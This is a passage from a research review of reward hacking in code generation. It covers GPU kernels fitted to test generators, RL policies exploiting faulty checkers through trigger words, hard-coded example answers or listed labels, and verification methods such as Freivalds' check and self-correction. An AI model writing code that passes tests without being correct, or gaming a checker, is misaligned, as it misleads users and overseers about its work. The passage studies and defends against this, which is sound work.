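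At least one failure was a well-known numerical mistake that people also make, rather than a shortcut. For a Level 2 problem, GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that calculates a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This formula is algebraically correct and saves a pass over the data, but it can lose precision when it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. On the standard inputs, the error stayed below 0.0001, within the tolerance of 0.001. It rose to 0.236 when the inputs were multiplied by 3, and to 0.089 when they were multiplied by 0.01.

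Zhang and colleagues don't say how many of the 35 problems involve shortcuts and how many involve numerical errors. They report that the negated inputs caught the most failures, and they attribute most of these to programs that return their input unchanged. About 30% of the failures on negated inputs also appeared on the inputs multiplied by 3 or 0.01. But even a failure that appears only on negated inputs doesn't prove that a program takes a shortcut. A careless programmer could easily write a kernel that starts its search for the largest element from 0 rather than minus infinity, which works on positive inputs but fails on negative ones.

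This distinction matters for judging the models, but a reward computed from the standard inputs can't reflect it. The unstable variance formula and the ReLU shortcut both pass on those inputs, and both run faster because of what they leave out, so selection could favour either one.

Ordinary errors may be much more common than shortcuts. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) checks kernels against 12 properties that a correct kernel must have. It examined 2,638 kernels that a public system had accepted. The standard random test passed 1,487 kernels that the stricter verifier rejected, and rejected only 14 that the stricter verifier passed. The 1,487 include wrong kernels of every kind, so this figure measures how much the standard test misses, not how often models fit their programs to it.

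### Kernels that passed the hidden tests

Zhang and colleagues also looked for shortcuts among the 453 kernels that passed the hidden tests and still beat the faster baseline. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, independently checked each kernel's code, and both flagged the same six. The team judged two of these legitimate and the other four, or 0.9% of the 453, to be shortcuts.

The clearest of the four comes from Kimi K2.6. The task is to compute the average hinge loss, max(0, 1−pt), where p is a prediction and t is its target, either 1 or −1. The predictions form a table with 32,768 rows and 32,768 columns, and each column has its own target. Kimi's kernel picks the target by row instead. It ran 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch.

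The error disappears on random inputs because the predictions are unrelated to the targets, so it hardly matters which target multiplies which prediction. The right and wrong averages typically differ by about 0.00001, far below the tolerance. Multiplying the inputs by 3, 0.01 or −1 doesn't make the predictions and targets related.

In use, predictions should be related to the targets. Suppose half of the targets are 1 and half are −1, and the predictions are 0.9 in columns with target 1 and 0.1 in the others. The correct loss is 0.6, but the kernel returns 1.0. These predictions all lie between 0 and 1, so the generator could produce such a table, but the probability is so small that it never will. A generator can therefore cover the right range of values and still miss a fault that depends on how the values relate to each other.

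The other three cases are weaker. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for cumulative products that stops multiplying along a row once the running product reaches exactly zero, and leaves the rest of the row at zero. With random numbers below 1, the product reaches zero within about 150 of the 32,768 elements. Zhang and colleagues count the kernel as a shortcut because it relies on the inputs to shrink the product so quickly. But zero times any finite number is zero, so the output can be wrong only if an infinity or an invalid value comes after that point. The 4.3-fold speedup does depend on the generator, and would shrink or vanish on numbers close to 1 because the loop would run much longer.

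A kernel by Gemini 3 Flash divides by √32 instead of computing the length of a vector of 32 parts, each scaled to length 1. This is exact unless one of the parts is zero. The last kernel, by Claude Sonnet 4.6, starts a recurrent network from zeros, whereas the reference starts from random numbers. After 512 steps the starting point has almost no effect on the output, and the change increased speed by only 2%.

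Four is therefore a poor estimate of how many wrong kernels passed the test. It includes at least one program that is correct on all finite inputs and leaves out others that are wrong. Claude alone flagged eight kernels, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect simplifications that happened to stay within the tolerance. GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34, mostly over invalid values and other edge cases. The audit also covered only kernels that beat PyTorch. As *LARK* (2026) points out, stricter suites also check a kernel only on the inputs they try, so its correctness on all others remains an assumption.

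### Outputs that barely depend on the input

The hinge loss is an average over about a billion numbers, and such averages barely change from one random draw to the next. Suppose a task is to compute the mean squared difference between two tensors, each containing a million independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The correct answer averages 1/6 and varies by only about 0.0002 between draws. A program that ignores its input and always returns 1/6 would pass nearly every test with a tolerance of 0.001. Adding more tests would help very little, because the correct answer is practically the same for every draw.

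Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, searched KernelBench for tasks with this and other weaknesses. They excluded 19 of the 100 Level 1 tasks. In eight of these, including four loss functions, the output changed by less than 0.01 across random inputs. When they removed all the excluded tasks from Levels 1 and 2, the average speedup of their own kernels fell from 3.13 to 1.49.

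Lange and colleagues also excluded tasks with inefficient reference programs, which were 11 of the 19 tasks excluded at Level 1, so that drop doesn't measure how much speed came from wrong programs. The two "cheating" kernels they print are both correct. One, 51 times as fast as PyTorch, multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix. It does this by scaling the first matrix's rows, which gives the same result with much less computation. The other, 124 times as fast, is for a task that uses softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. In this task the list has only one element, so the answer is always 1, and the kernel writes in that value directly. Both tasks are badly designed, but better test inputs wouldn't make either kernel fail.

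In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) found wrong kernels that passed because the input was so large. KernelBench's softmax task has rows of 393,216 elements. Since the outputs in a row sum to 1, the average output is about 0.0000025. At the lower numerical precision that Agarwal and colleagues used, the test accepts errors of up to 0.01, so a tensor of zeros passes. The same was true of four of the 60 tasks they examined.

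Two kernels passed this way. One applied softmax separately to blocks of 1,024 elements, so each row summed to 384 instead of 1. Agarwal and colleagues treated it as their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a 283-fold speedup, which they investigated because it was physically impossible.

The inputs trigger these faults, since the output is wrong on practically every tensor of this size, but the comparison is too lenient to detect them. The problem is in the oracle, so changing the input values doesn't fix it. Even with the stricter tolerance of 0.001 that Zhang and colleagues used, an all-zero output would pass on all four versions of the softmax inputs, because the correct outputs stay tiny whatever the sign or scale of the inputs. Using shorter rows or checking that each row sums to 1 would expose the fault.

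### When specialising is legitimate

Fast kernels often depend on a fixed input shape. For one Level 2 problem with 64 channels, GPT-5.5 wrote a loop with a fixed limit of 64. The compiler can then unroll the loop and keep the intermediate values in the processor's fastest memory, which contributed to a 2.2-fold speedup. The kernel skips any channels after the 64th, so a network with 128 channels would get a wrong result without an error message. The kernel was one of the two flagged kernels that Zhang and colleagues judged legitimate.

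They argue that shape specialisation is the main reason hand-written kernels beat general libraries, and that testing other shapes would penalise good engineering, so they vary only the input values. Lange and colleagues, by contrast, criticise KernelBench because testing on a single input configuration can't show whether a kernel is general-purpose. Lin and colleagues test each problem at around 16 sizes, with different batch sizes and sequence lengths.

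Both positions are reasonable because they assume different uses. If a company runs one network with 64 channels, inputs with 128 channels have zero probability under U, and a failure on them doesn't matter. For a kernel in a public library, 128-channel inputs might make up a large part of U. Almost any use of ReLU, however, includes negative inputs. The input shape a generator uses can be a requirement, but its range of values is usually chosen for convenience by whoever wrote the test.

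The structure of the code isn't enough to tell the two cases apart. The ReLU program checks the shape, takes a fast path if it matches and otherwise runs a general kernel, which is how a careful engineer would write a specialised kernel. But it is correct at every shape except the tested one. The kernel with 64 channels is more defensible, even though it has no fallback and is wrong at larger sizes.

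The second kernel that Zhang and colleagues cleared is harder to judge. The task is a vision network whose reference program uses 512-element vectors by default, but the test sets the length to 128. GPT-5.5's kernel adds up only the first 128 terms of each product, so it is correct for the tested configuration but would omit three quarters of the terms at the default setting.

*Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) proposes settling such questions in advance with a written contract for each kernel. Among other things, the contract states which numerical formats, shapes and ranges of values the kernel accepts, and how far its output may differ from a reference. In one example, the kernel supports vectors of 64, 128 or 256 elements and must report an error for any other length. A kernel that returns a wrong answer for 96 elements instead of reporting an error violates the contract.

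Under a rule like this, the fixed limit of 64 channels is acceptable if the kernel declares it and rejects larger inputs. The ReLU shortcut could comply only by declaring that it doesn't accept negative numbers, which would make it useless. A contract can also justify skipping work. Agarwal and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 wrote a kernel for multiplying upper triangular matrices that computes only half of the output. This is correct because the task guarantees that the inputs are upper triangular, so the other half of the product is always zero.

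A kernel can produce correct output for every input shape and still be tuned for speed at particular shapes. When Lange and colleagues ran their optimised kernels on new shapes, the kernels for two simpler operations lost some of their speed advantage, while the kernel for a more complex block from an image-recognition network kept it. A developer who measures speed at only one shape can therefore overestimate the speedup in use, and correctness tests won't reveal the error.

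### What the prompt gave away

KernelBench's prompt includes the input function, so the models in these tests didn't have to discover the generator's limits. GPT-5.5 was given the exact shape and range of values when it wrote the ReLU program. Zhang and colleagues eliminated all four shortcuts in their audit by removing this information from the prompt (discussed later). A policy that can't see the generator would have to infer the generator's limits from the task or from rewards.

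Zhang and colleagues did not train any of the models either. Their study shows that current models write programs fitted to a known generator and that the standard score rewards these programs, but it can't show that the models learned to do this from the score. Earlier training by the developers may have encouraged it, but the study has no comparison that could test this. Agarwal and colleagues likewise note that their two faulty softmax kernels arose "with no optimisation pressure".

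Taking the best of five samples adds mild selection. If a model writes a shortcut in 10% of its attempts, a set of five will include at least one shortcut 41% of the time, and the shortcut will usually be the fastest kernel that passes. Shortcuts therefore look more common under the standard score than they are in single attempts. Reinforcement learning would strengthen this selection by making the selected program more likely in the next round.

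Baronio and colleagues trained on a reward of this kind. They report that smaller models copied the PyTorch reference or called it from their own code, while a stronger model wrote kernels for the easy operations and left the expensive ones in PyTorch. They don't report any kernels fitted to the values of the random inputs.

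## Whether training teaches policies to exploit gaps in tests

Models can write kernels fitted to a test generator in the prompt, but this doesn't show that training on test results taught them to do so. To find out, an experiment must record a policy's programs throughout training and compare their rewards with the results of a more reliable check.

A policy can come to earn reward for wrong programs in two ways. In selection, the untrained model already writes wrong programs that pass the tests, and training makes them more common at about the same rate as correct programs that pass, so their share of passing programs should stay roughly flat. In learned exploitation, training raises that share because the wrong programs are easier to produce or earn more reward. Finding the same wrong programs in the untrained model doesn't rule out learned exploitation, since training can only reinforce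 programs that the policy writes at least occasionally.

### Errors planted in an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues planted errors in a checker, so they always knew which answers were correct. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and four answers to each question. Both models started at about 20% accuracy. After training with each version of the checker, they measured accuracy on 500 new questions.

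| What the checker did | Qwen, correct answers | OLMo, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Made no errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepted answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

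The random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo still ended 13.5 points behind when the checker rejected half of its right answers. The systematic false passes did more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every answer passed by about step 50, so the rewards no longer separated better answers from worse ones and accuracy plateaued. With "python" as the trigger, accuracy fell far below its starting level.

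The two trigger words had different effects because the models did more than insert them. A model rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then worked through the sum, but one rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code, which it couldn't run, and made up the output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) × Σ A*(y_i), with the sum over the answers y_i in S_t

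Here S_t is the set of answers that contain the trigger, and A* is the advantage each answer would get from a checker that makes no errors. C(t) is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group. For example, if two of four answers are right, the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. A trigger that appears in one right answer and both wrong ones has a conditional advantage of −1/3.

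They then tried about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, training OLMo once with each. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's answers before training. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and those with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage died out early and did little harm. For example, "reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers before training, and the model trained with it ended with an average true reward of 0.02. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9%, and the model trained with it ended at 0.89.

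The checker's overall error rate predicted the damage poorly. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced worse models. The damage also depended on which model was trained. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote "python" during training, so it learned about as well as with a perfect checker.

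These experiments show that a policy can learn to exploit a systematic error without anyone telling it about the error, but they can't show how often ordinary test suites contain such errors. One word worked on every question, whereas a gap in a program's tests may help with only one task.

### A trigger that pays only half the time

Egashira and colleagues also made the "python" trigger unreliable. When the checker accepted such answers 80% of the time, learning was much slower, but the full collapse no longer occurred. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, began to recover after about 100 steps, and ended below its level under normal training. When the checker accepted them 50% of the time, neither model exploited the trigger, and training was close to normal.

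The paper gives no cause for this result. Gupta and Joshi attribute it to a conditional advantage that was too low, but this can't be the full explanation, because conditional advantage depends only on the model's answers and which of them are correct. At the start of training, it is therefore the same however often the trigger is rewarded.

A comparison of rewards fits the results better. A model that has learned the arithmetic gets an average reward of about 0.9 per answer. Using a trigger gets an average of 1 if it is always rewarded, 0.8 if it is rewarded 80% of the time, and 0.5 if it is rewarded half the time, so only the first gets more than doing the arithmetic. This comparison is also incomplete. Early in training, Qwen got only about a fifth of its answers right, so even the trigger rewarded half the time would have given it a higher average reward.

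Fresh random tests create a similar situation for faulty programs, which pass only some of the time. The classical formula gives the failure rate that corresponds to each level of reward.

| Chance that the faulty program passes | Failure rate with 20 fresh tests | Failure rate with 100 fresh tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.4% | 0.69% |
| 80% | 1.1% | 0.22% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 0.01% |

If the arithmetic result carries over to code, 20 fresh tests could stop a policy from adopting a fault that affects 3.4% of the generator's inputs. They would do little to stop a fault that affects one input in 10,000, because code with that fault passes all 20 tests 99.8% of the time, which makes it similar to the trigger that always earned a reward.

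If the 20 inputs in a stored suite happen to miss even the more common fault, the suite doesn't protect against it, because code with that fault receives the reward every time.

### Gaps in an existing test suite

The best evidence against learned exploitation comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. The study uses MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. It compares two versions of GRPO training on the same 250 exercises, one that rewards programs for passing the original tests and one that rewards them for passing the generated tests. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with five runs of 400 steps for each version. The main comparisons were preregistered.

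Many programs passed the original tests but failed the generated ones. If training had taught the policy to exploit this gap, the share of such programs among those rewarded should have grown. It went from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last, a change within the margin of error. On 292 held-out tasks, models trained on the generated tests did only 0.20 percentage points better than those trained on the original tests. The upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points at 95% confidence, half of the 1.5-point margin set in the plan.

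Two other models gave similar results. The share stayed flat in Llama-3.2-1B and fell slightly in deepseek-coder-1.3b. Doubling training to 800 steps did not raise the share in either. This is good evidence against growth in the DeepSeek model, but the Llama runs would have missed a rise of four percentage points 63% of the time.

Some of the generated tests reject correct code, use invalid inputs or time out, so not every rejected program was wrong. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the generated tests in the Qwen runs confirmed bugs in 47.6%, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. This figure started at 69% and fell as the auditor excused more kinds of failure. The confirmed share was 45% for the DeepSeek model and 63% for the Llama model, whose programs received the least thorough audit.

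The untrained models also produced most of the recurring wrong outputs. The study sampled new programs from the three untrained models and checked them for 11 of these outputs. Nine of the 11 made up at least as large a share of the untrained models' false passes as of the trained models'. The policy did not converge on a single exploit either. On the task with the most persistent leak, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different.

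This happened even though the updates often favoured wrong programs. In 11.9% of the Qwen groups with at least one passing program, all the passing programs failed the generated tests but still received all of the group's positive advantage.

The earlier analysis of equal rewards predicts this flat share, since a false pass and a correct program for the same task earn the same reward. The share also had little room to grow on the worst tasks, where every passing program from the untrained model failed the generated tests. During training, 94.6% of the rewarded programs in groups with mixed results on these tasks were still false passes.

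Training against the original tests changed the models only modestly, which limits what the null result can show. Both versions gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, so a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the average gain. Longer training that improved the models more might also give them more opportunity to exploit gaps in the tests. The study estimates that it couldn't reliably detect differences of about 0.2 to 1.5 points.

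Both test sets were also fixed, and the study used the generated tests to judge the original ones. It therefore counted a program as correct if the program failed only on inputs that neither set contained. The argument about random tests predicts this kind of fault, so the study could not have found such faults in programs written by the models trained on the generated tests.

### Patches to real software

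Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, ran a similar comparison on larger programs. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to fix reported problems in code repositories, using tasks from the SWE-Gym collection. The model saw the problem report but not the tests.

They used two language models to look for wrong patches among those that passed. They counted a patch as a confirmed false pass only if both models judged it wrong and a script exposed the error by giving the same output on the original code and the reference fix but a different output on the patch. Of 1,854 distinct passing patches from the untrained model, 26.1% were confirmed false passes and another 37.3% were undetermined.

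They turned the scripts into 493 new tests for 143 of the 512 training tasks. When the model trained without them, the new tests would have rejected about 19% of its passing patches on those 143 tasks. This rate of false passes again stayed about the same throughout training.

Training with the new tests barely changed this. The reward on the affected tasks was about 13 points lower, but nearly all of the drop came from stricter grading. In two runs, policies trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often than policies trained without them. Scores on the two held-out benchmarks changed by −0.1 and +1.1 points, within the variation between runs.

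The null result is weaker evidence than it seems. Training lasted 80 steps and covered each task only two or three times. The new tests caught a quarter of the false passes in a sample of training patches, so most wrong patches still earned the reward. The held-out benchmarks use ordinary tests that also accept wrong patches, so the benchmark scores can't be used to tell whether the policy writes fewer false passes, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out.

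*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a plausible wrong patch earned the full reward on 5,351 of 17,861 tasks. It also reports that strengthening weak tests lowered the apparent success rate in training but improved held-out performance. According to Zhang, Xu and colleagues, this comparison used single runs, but all 4,889 of its tasks had loose tests. In their own study, only about a quarter of the tasks had new tests, which could explain why they found no clear benefit from stronger tests.

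### Hard-coded examples and listed labels

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that false passes did come to dominate. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on 950 programming problems for up to 400 steps, with ten runs per model. The prompt contained a few example tests, and a program earned the full reward if it passed either the complete test suite or just those examples.

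At first, most programs that passed only the examples were failed attempts at a real solution. Hard-coded answers were much rarer, but they came to dominate as training went on. One program for a grid-colouring problem returned stored answers for three grid sizes and 0 for all others. On a difficult problem, copying a few answers is far easier than writing a working algorithm, so hard-coding earns the reward more reliably.

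The conditions strongly favoured this outcome because the prompt included the tests, asked for "the most minimalist" code and said that it should pass the examples. A policy would find it harder to discover the limits of a hidden generator. Deng and colleagues also counted a program as a hack only if it passed every example and failed all the other tests. Partly correct programs that passed the examples earned the same reward but were not counted. The experiment therefore shows that one kind of false pass increased, but not necessarily that the total did.

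Helff, Delfosse and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a logic task (*LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, 2026). The model receives descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to write a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The usual checker tests only whether the rule labels every train in the task correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

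The alternative checker is isomorphic, meaning that it applies the rule to a copy of the task with the same structure but different names. For example, train 0 might become train 7 while its red car stays red. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, but a list of the old train names fails.

One experiment tested whether the checker causes the shortcut by training two copies of the language model Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO for about 500 steps, one with the usual checker and one with the isomorphic checker. In the copy trained with the usual checker, the rewards under both checkers rose together until about step 250. Then the usual reward kept rising while the isomorphic reward levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. In the copy trained with the isomorphic checker, the gap stayed near zero.

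This is direct evidence that a policy can learn to exploit a checker, and that a different checker can remove the incentive. But each checker was used in only one run. The prompt also included the labelled trains, which were all the model needed for the shortcut.

The isomorphic checker doesn't catch every bad rule either. It leaves colours and other attributes unchanged, so a rule that describes each eastbound train by its particular combination of cars would pass under both sets of names, even though it could fail on new trains.

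Helff and colleagues also tested finished models on 1,000 tasks. GPT-5-nano used shortcuts on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks, while GPT-4o and several other models that they classify as not trained with such rewards never did. This comparison is less convincing than the training runs because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Reinforcement learning also didn't always lead to shortcuts, since the 7- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 models had gone through it and used none. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had trained for longer, used 13.

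### Why the results differ

| Study | What passed wrongly | Did one trick work on most tasks? | Training steps | Did it grow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues | Answers containing "python" | Yes | 500 | Yes |
| Deng and colleagues | Hard-coded example answers | Yes | Up to 400 | Yes |
| Helff and colleagues | Lists of train names | Yes | About 500 | Yes |
| *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* | Various bugs the original tests missed | No | 400 and 800 | No |
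| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Patches that broke other code | No | 80 | No |

False passes may have grown in some studies because one easy trick worked on most tasks. Each time the policy used the trick on one task, training made it more likely on the others. In the MBPP and SWE-Gym studies, the gaps in the tests differed from task to task, so there was no single trick to reinforce. Li and colleagues' experiment with shared wrong answers, described earlier, supports this explanation. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since false passes grew in models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and didn't grow in models with 1 to 9 billion. Egashira and colleagues saw the same "python" collapse in a larger OLMo, for example. The studies in the table also differ in many other ways, and none of them varied only whether one trick worked on most tasks.

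Gupta and Joshi sort the evidence by whether a policy can exploit the error, and they class the gaps in MBPP's tests as errors it can't exploit. This summarises the results well but makes prediction difficult, because the MBPP policies did collect reward for wrong programs without shifting towards them.

A random generator's blind spots could belong to either group. An unusual bug in one sorting function can't be reused on other tasks. But if a pipeline tests thousands of contest problems only on small inputs, slow brute-force programs will pass on most of them. Brute force then works across many tasks and is usually easier to write than an efficient algorithm, which are the two features of the tricks that grew. On the present evidence, learned exploitation of a generator's limits is most plausible in cases like this.

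### Why selection alone matters

If the share of false passes stays flat during training, training isn't making a pass less reliable, but a pass may have been unreliable from the start. In the MBPP study, about 15% of rewarded Qwen programs failed the generated tests, and nearly half of those, or about 7% of all rewarded programs, had confirmed bugs. That 7% share was about the same early and late in training.

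Failure rates varied widely between tasks. On the 77 training tasks that an audit of the untrained model had marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the generated tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. If nearly half of those failures were also real bugs, more than one in five rewarded programs on the leaky tasks were wrong.

Selection can also increase the number of wrong programs without changing their share of the passes, as in the earlier example of two sorting programs with equal rewards. Treating every pass as proof of correctness is then wrong for the same fraction of passes as before training.

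An early measurement stays useful under selection but can miss learned exploitation altogether. The MBPP audit used only 16 samples per task from the untrained model, yet its ranking of the tasks had a rank correlation of 0.80 with their later share of false passes. In the logic experiment, the two checkers' rewards still agreed after 200 steps, so comparing them at that point would have shown no problem.

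### The missing experiment

A literature search in December 2026 found no study that trains a policy on freshly drawn random inputs and then compares the remaining failures with how often the generator produces each kind of input. Gupta and Joshi also report that nobody has directly measured how often a policy's own outputs exploit a checker as training proceeds.

Existing work comes close to testing whether training teaches policies to exploit gaps in tests. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* asks a model to make each new input structurally different from the previous ones, and Chambon and colleagues include edge cases. Both rely on stored inputs. *ATGen* (2025) trains a test generator adversarially and uses it to reward a code model. The code model's reward kept rising with this generator and stagnated with an untrained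 one, but reward curves don't show which inputs still cause failures.

The experiment needs many tasks, such as sorting, that each have a trusted reference program and a test generator with known probabilities. Several copies of the same model would train on 20 fresh tests per program, with a different share of long lists in the test inputs for each copy.

| Share of long lists in testing | Average reward lost by a program that fails on all long lists |
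|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% |
| 1 in 2 | Almost 100% |

If the argument is right, faults on long lists should survive in the first two copies and become rare in the last two. To measure this, the researchers would collect programs that passed the tests at regular intervals during training and run each on thousands of lists of every length, including ones the training generator did not produce.

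The comparison also needs copies that train only on long lists, because long lists may be harder to sort correctly, in which case every policy would fail on them more often. If the generator is the cause, policies that train on long lists should have more faults on short ones.

One way to separate selection from exploitation is to draw many programs from the untrained model, keep those that pass the same tests, and compare their faults with those in the trained policy's passing programs. If the trained policy's programs fail on rarely sampled inputs no more often than the untrained model's, selection is enough to explain the result. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of passing programs with such a fault would require about 430 independent programs in each group. Programs from one training run aren't independent, so the experiment would also need several runs per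 generator. Repeating it with stored test suites would show how much protection fresh inputs add.

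## Checks that catch failures a fixed generator misses

More tests from the same generator can't expose a fault that occurs only on inputs the generator never produces, whether or not training encouraged the fault. Developers can instead use the mathematics of the task to check or correct outputs, choose tests after reading the program, hide the generator from the policy, or examine a sample of passing programs more closely. Only the mathematical checks have a guarantee that holds for every program, and they exist for only some tasks.

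### Checking a matrix product

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a matrix product much faster than computing it. Suppose a program returns the matrix C as the product of A and B, all of size n by n. The checker draws a random vector r whose entries are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and compares the two sides of

A(Br) = Cr

The two sides always agree if C is correct, and differ with probability at least 1/2 if C has any wrong entry. Let E = AB − C be the error matrix, and suppose E_ij is not zero. Entry i of Er is a sum that includes E_ij × r_j. Whatever the other entries of r are, changing r_j from 0 to 1 changes this sum by E_ij, so the sum can't be zero for both values of r_j.

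The chance that a check with 20 random vectors misses a wrong product is therefore below one in a million. Checking each vector takes about 3n² multiplications, while standard matrix multiplication takes n³. For 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, checking with 20 vectors takes about 1/68 as many multiplications as computing the product the standard way.

The probability of 1/2 doesn't depend on which entries are wrong or on how training selected the program, because the checker draws r after the program has returned C. But the check covers only that one output. If a developer uses it as the oracle in training, A and B still come from the test generator, so a program that fails only on matrices larger than any the generator produces still passes.

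To protect the program's users, the developer has to run the check on every product the program computes in use and switch to a trusted routine when a product fails. Each call then returns a wrong product with probability below one in a million, whatever the use distribution is, so the density ratio no longer matters.

The same approach works for the sorting program that fails on lists of more than 50 elements. A short wrapper can check each output for the two properties of a correct sort, ascending order and unchanged contents. If either is missing, the wrapper calls the standard library's sort. For the 5% of calls with long lists, users wait a little longer but get the right answer. The check uses no randomness, so it never misses a wrong output.

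Rounding weakens Freivalds' check. GPU kernels compute with limited precision, so the two sides of the check differ slightly even when the kernel is correct, and the checker has to allow a tolerance that also lets small errors through. Other tasks have no fast check. If a program returns the lowest possible cost of a schedule, confirming that no cheaper schedule exists can be as hard as the original task.

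### Correcting a program with random inputs

In 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed that for some tasks, a program that is right on most inputs can be used to get the right answer on every input. The simplest case is a linear function, for which f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y). One example is multiplying x by 7 and keeping the remainder after division by some number m.

Let P be a program for f. To find f(x), the corrector draws r uniformly from all m possible inputs and returns

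P(x+r) − P(r)

with the addition and subtraction also done modulo m. For any fixed x, both r and x+r are uniformly random. If P errs on 1% of inputs, each call has a 1% chance of an error, so the result is wrong with probability at most 2%. This is true for every x, including those on which P itself always errs.

Repeating the calculation with new values of r and taking the majority answer reduces the error quickly. With five trials, the majority is wrong at most 0.008% of the time, and with nine, less than once in 2.6 million. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) summarises the general result that, for any chosen β, both the test of P and the correction can be accurate with probability 1−β.

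For these tasks, self-correction provides what premise 2 had to assume. A tester can draw 459 uniformly random inputs and, if P passes them all, conclude with 99% confidence that its failure rate on uniform inputs is below 1%. That bound alone doesn't help a user whose inputs all lie in the failing 1%. With the corrector, that user gets the right answer at least 98% of the time from a single trial, and almost always from nine trials.

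The tester can check whether P is linear without a reference program, by drawing random x and y and comparing P(x+y) with P(x) + P(y). A program that always returns 0 also passes this test, so the tester has to confirm that P computes the intended linear function, for instance by comparing the corrected value at 1 with the known value of f(1).

Tasks with suitable structure include multiplication and exponentiation in modular arithmetic, matrix multiplication, and polynomials. Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues (1991) extended the theory to polynomials and approximate functions in *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions*. For a polynomial of degree d over a large enough finite field, the values at d+1 points x+r, x+2r and so on, with r chosen at random, determine the value at x. A cubic therefore takes four calls to the program, and if the program fails on 1%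 of inputs, each trial gives a wrong answer with probability at most 4%.

Most programming tasks have no such equations. For example, there is no general way to parse a file by parsing random files and combining the results. Sorting has part of the structure, because the right output doesn't depend on the order of the input, so a wrapper can shuffle every list before sorting it. If a program fails only on ten-element lists already in ascending order, it would then fail about once in 3.6 million calls on lists of ten different numbers, even if users only submit sorted lists. But shuffling doesn't change a list's length, so it can't help with the program that fails on lists of more than 50 elements.

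Self-correction also assumes that one call doesn't affect the next. The developer has to run P without letting it store anything between calls.

### When a finite set of tests settles the question

For one kind of sorting program, the sorting network, passing a finite list of tests proves correctness on all inputs. A sorting network has a fixed number of wires, each carrying one number, and a fixed sequence of comparators. Each comparator swaps the numbers on two wires if they are in the wrong order. Which wires it compares never depends on the results of earlier comparisons.

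According to the zero-one principle, a network that correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones correctly sorts every list of numbers. A 16-input network therefore needs at most 2^16 (65,536) tests, compared with about 21 trillion to try every order of 16 different numbers.

The proof converts any input that a network sorts incorrectly into a list of zeros and ones that it also sorts incorrectly. If the network puts a larger number b before a smaller number a, the proof replaces every number in the input up to a with 0 and every larger number with 1. This replacement never reverses the order of two numbers, so each comparator's outputs are the same as before, with each number replaced by its 0 or 1. The new output therefore has a 1 where b was, before a 0 where a was.

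Testing all 65,536 lists of zeros and ones is much stronger than sampling from them. A network that fails on exactly one of these lists would pass 100 uniformly random ones about 99.8% of the time. The n/N limit on hidden faults doesn't apply here, because a sorting network that correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones also correctly sorts every list of numbers.

Ordinary sorting code can pass all 65,536 tests on 16-item lists of zeros and ones and still be useless. For example, a program could count the zeros and ones and write them out in order if the list contains nothing else, and return any other list unchanged. To use the zero-one principle in training, a developer could have the policy write only a list of wire pairs and let trusted code carry out the comparisons. The guarantee then covers everything the policy can write, but only for sorting and only for small networks, because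 each additional wire doubles the number of tests. A network with 32 wires requires about 4.3 billion.

### Tests that change with the programs

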